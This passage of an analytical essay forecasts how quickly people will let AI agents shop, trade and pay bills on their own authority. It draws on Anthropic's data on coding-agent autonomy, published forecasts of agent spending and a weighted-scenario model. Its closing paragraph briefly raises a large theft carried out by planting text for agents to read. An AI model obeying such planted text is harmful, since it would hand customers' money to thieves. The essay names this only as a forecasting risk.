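Experienced users kept paying attention, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users checking each step beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This way of supervising suits programming, where a user can usually restore yesterday's version of a file. It suits money less well, because a Robinhood customer gets an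 alert once the trade is done, and a wire transfer may be impossible to recall. In a sample of nearly a million actions that businesses' agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions in the same sample, and no other field, including finance, accounted for more than a few percent. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 on a ten-point scale of independence, among the highest of any activity, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. About 73% of all the actions appeared to have a person involved somewhere.

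Coding agents have spread to new projects more slowly than their existing users have relaxed approvals. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that show signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. A small share that doubles in a year implies a b of about 0.7, so coding agents are spreading at least as fast as high-frequency trading did, and perhaps as fast as mortgage software. For agents that handle money, this suggests forecasting how many people connect one separately from how many of those people stop approving what it does.

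### Do institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, building a useful product with it and getting that product into wide use are separate stages, and that the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and work around them. On this view, AI will spread as fast as organisations, laws and habits change, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

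They restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI had advanced a great deal by then, and the three expect rapid progress to continue. They call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

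If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about the chasm, agents should gain authority over company bills long before they gain much over savings. Matching an invoice against an order has a checkable answer, and so does finding the cheapest pair of a particular shoe. Choosing investments has no checkable answer, or at least not for years.

Anthropic's study gives their argument some support. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released better models, and the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds. The company concluded that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them.

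On the other side, forecasts of slow AI progress have mostly been wrong. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

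Test scores have little to do with whether people will let AI control their bank accounts. Todd's revenue figures are more relevant because they measure what customers spent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. So customers bought AI faster than expected, and institutions held them back less than someone who believes AI spreads slowly would probably have guessed.

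But revenue measures use, and people can use a system widely without giving it much authority. Lenders did this with some older systems, such as credit scores for small businesses. Similarly, a company can spend millions on agents that draft payments for a person to release. The two bodies of evidence are consistent if forecasts of what AI can do and how much people will use it should be raised, but forecasts of delegated authority should not. The robo-advisor forecasts were about delegation, and the ones that were badly wrong were too high.

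### Forecasts of agent spending by 2030

Consultancies and research firms have published at least six forecasts of shopping through agents in 2030. Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots*, Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) and EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) cover the US. Bain's dollar figures come from Digital Commerce 360 (2025). On Tap Group's *The $1 Trillion Agentic Commerce Forecast* describes a forecast by McKinsey and ICSC, a shopping-centre trade body. Pérez's *El comercio agéntico podría mover 1,5 billones de dólares en 2030* (2026) reports Juniper Research's forecast, and MediaPost's *PHD, WARC* (2026) reports one by two marketing firms.

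| Forecaster | Amount in 2030 | Where | Share of online retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $190 billion to $385 billion | US | 10% likely, about 20% at the top |
| EMARKETER | Nearly $300 billion | US | 15% |
| Bain | $300 billion to $500 billion | US | 15% to 25% |
| McKinsey and ICSC | $1 trillion | US | Over half, on Forrester's total |
| Juniper Research | $1.5 trillion | Worldwide, including purchases by businesses | Not comparable |
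| PHD and WARC | $3.35 trillion | Ten countries | Not comparable |

Forrester expects Americans to spend $6.2 trillion at retailers in 2030, excluding cars and petrol. Retail Dive reports that it expects 29% of that, or about $1.8 trillion, to be spent online. The $1 trillion forecast would be 56% of that online total. It may include purchases in physical shops that an agent helped with, but if it doesn't, most online shopping would have to move to agents in four years.

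Definitions differ here as much as they did for robo-advisors. Bain counts sales that agents start, influence or complete, so its total could include a shopper who asks an agent which vacuum cleaner to buy and then makes the purchase herself. *Your Next Buyer Could Be An Agent. Stock Two Shelves* (Hex-ko, 2026) lists two forecasts for 2029 that the accountancy firm PwC had collected. EMARKETER expected 8.8% of online transactions to go through agents, while the marketing agency Merkle used a much looser definition and expected up to 50% to involve agents or "answer engines".

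The robo-advisor record suggests checking the starting figure before the growth rate. A.T. Kearney's forecast for 2020 was several times too high, largely because its estimate of the market in 2015 was also too high. EMARKETER's forecast starts from just under $50 billion in 2026, or 3% of US online sales. The research that Mastercard cited in July put agents at 0.2% of the value of online sales worldwide. The first share is 15 times the second, though they cover different places and almost certainly different things.

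EMARKETER's growth rate, by contrast, is unremarkable. Going from 3% to 15% in four years means:

b = [ln(15/85) - ln(3/97)] / 4 = (-1.73 + 3.48) / 4 = 0.44

This falls between high-frequency trading and mortgage software. But if the same growth starts from 0.2%, agents would reach only 1.1% of online sales in 2030, or about $20 billion in the US. If the true American share today is three times the worldwide share, they would reach about 3%.

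The same calculation gives the b that agents would need to meet the forecasts. To get from 0.2% in mid-2026 to 10% in 2030, Morgan Stanley's likely case, they would need a b of 1.0. To reach 25%, the upper end of Bain's range, they would need 1.3. In the older set, only small-business credit scoring spread that quickly, with a b between 1.03 and 1.19 among large US banks. Millions of shoppers would therefore have to adopt agents about as fast as 95 large banks adopted a scoring formula to meet Morgan Stanley's forecast, and faster to meet Bain's upper figure. Coding agents show that faster adoption is possible, at least among people who use the software all day.

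The lower forecasts could easily come true if they count all shopping that AI affects in some way, much as Cerulli's robo-advisor forecast came close once the count included services with human advisers. But these histories are evidence against reading the forecasts as amounts that agents will spend on their own authority. Firms that sell advice on the coming change also have some interest in it being large.

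Forrester is more cautious about 2027. It expects about 5% of consumers, mostly younger people, to rely on agents for the whole process from choosing a product to ordering it, according to CFi.CN. If those people used agents for a fifth of their online spending, and spent about as much as everyone else, agents would handle 1% of all online spending. That would be five times today's worldwide estimate and a third of what EMARKETER already counts.

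MediaPost's *AI Agents Forecast To Drive $100B In Sales By Next Year* (2026) reports a forecast of $100 billion in sales for 2027, which will soon provide an early test. The worldwide estimate of 0.2% works out at about $13 billion, so sales as defined in that estimate would have to grow nearly eightfold to meet the forecast.

### Turning several histories into one range

A forecaster with several plausible reference classes can work out what each implies for the same quantity on the same date, decide how much weight each deserves, and report the spread. For example, she could use four scenarios to forecast the share of Robinhood's customers who will have an agent account in September 2030. Three assume growth towards a ceiling of 100%, at the speed of mortgage software, high-frequency trading or autopay. The fourth assumes growth at the speed of mortgage software towards a ceiling of 2%,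 like the robo-advisors'.

She has to run each scenario to 2030 before averaging the results, because growth compounds. The two scenarios give 18% and 0.7% of customers in 2030, which average 9.4%. If she averaged the speeds of mortgage software and autopay first, she would get a speed of 0.51, which would give 3.8% of customers in 2030.

The weights below are a judgement. They favour the slow scenarios because the customers are households, which have nearly always been slower than firms. The fast scenario still gets a fifth of the weight because agents are cheap to try and the evidence from coding suggests fast adoption.

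| Scenario | Share of customers, 2030 | Weight now | Accounts expected, September 2027 | Weight if the count is 400,000 | Weight if it is 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage software's speed, ceiling 100% | 18% | 20% | 378,000 | 44% | 8% |
| Mortgage software's speed, ceiling 2% | 1.9% | 25% | 272,000 | 35% | 25% |
| High-frequency trading's speed | 1.9% | 25% | 207,000 | 15% | 33% |
| Autopay's speed | 0.7% | 30% | 162,000 | 6% | 35% |

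The middle estimate is about 2% of customers, in a range from 0.7% to 18%. That would be about 540,000 accounts if the number of customers doesn't change. The weighted average is 4.8%, but three-quarters of it comes from the single fast scenario, so it poorly describes what is likely. Doubling the weight on that scenario would raise the average to about 8% but not change the middle estimate.

Opening an account doesn't by itself authorize an agent to act alone. If the coding figures are any guide, between 20% and 40% of people with an agent might let it act without approvals. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives a range of 0.14% to 7% of customers, or one in 700 to one in 14. Applying the slowest and fastest speeds to money gives 0.09% to 2.6% of assets. That is about $340 million to $10 billion of the $396 billion that Pawar gives for the whole platform.

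Companies that pay invoices need different weights, with perhaps half or more on the speed of mortgage software. The fastest older systems all belonged to firms, and an invoice agent saves a firm the same few minutes thousands of times. No published series yet tracks how many companies let agents pay bills without human approval, so the formula has no starting share for them.

### Which observations would shift it

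The last two columns of the table show how one new number would change the weights. The rule multiplies each old weight by a measure of how well that scenario predicted the number, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(-z² / 2), where z = ln(actual / predicted) / ln(1.5)

The 1.5 reflects an assumption that even a correct scenario would typically miss by about that factor. If Robinhood reports 400,000 agent accounts in September 2027, that would almost rule out growth at autopay's speed. But it would barely help distinguish fast growth towards 100% from fast growth towards 2%, because the two curves look alike until the 2% curve begins to flatten.

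Account numbers may soon become a worse guide to how much control people give agents. In September Robinhood announced agents built into its app, which need no linking and come with one AI model free until the end of 2026. These will probably attract many customers, but they ask for approval of each trade unless the customer changes the setting, so a jump in accounts after the launch would mostly reflect easier access. The number of accounts with approvals switched off would be far more useful. So would the number of customers using Loops, a feature Robinhood said was coming that turns a strategy into an instruction the agent repeats day and night. A Loop with approvals off is a full standing authorisation that leaves open both the amount and the choice of shares.

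Balances in agent accounts are the next thing to watch. If people with agents trusted them with as much money as the average customer keeps on the platform, agents' share of the money would rise about eightfold without any new accounts. At the rate mortgage software grew, that increase would take more than two years.

Defaults and access could raise the ceiling. If a bank switched on a bill-paying agent for every customer, much as employers put workers into target-date funds, the speeds at which people adopted autopay and robo-advisors would be irrelevant to that product. Amazon could have a similar effect on shopping by letting outside agents buy from its site. Covering agents' purchases with a rule like Britain's Direct Debit Guarantee should also raise the ceiling, though we can't tell from the British evidence by how much.

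The strongest reason to lower the forecast would be a large theft, carried out by planting text for agents to read, that hits many customers of different companies within days. Reports of the theft would be weak evidence on their own, since public confidence fell after Knight Capital's failure and trading by software carried on. The balances in agent accounts three to twelve months later would be much stronger evidence. If customers had moved their money back by then, the nearest precedent would be institutions' brief retreat from trading algorithms in 2007 and 2008. If they hadn't, the nearest precedent would be portfolio insurance, and the 2% ceiling would deserve far more than a quarter of the weight.
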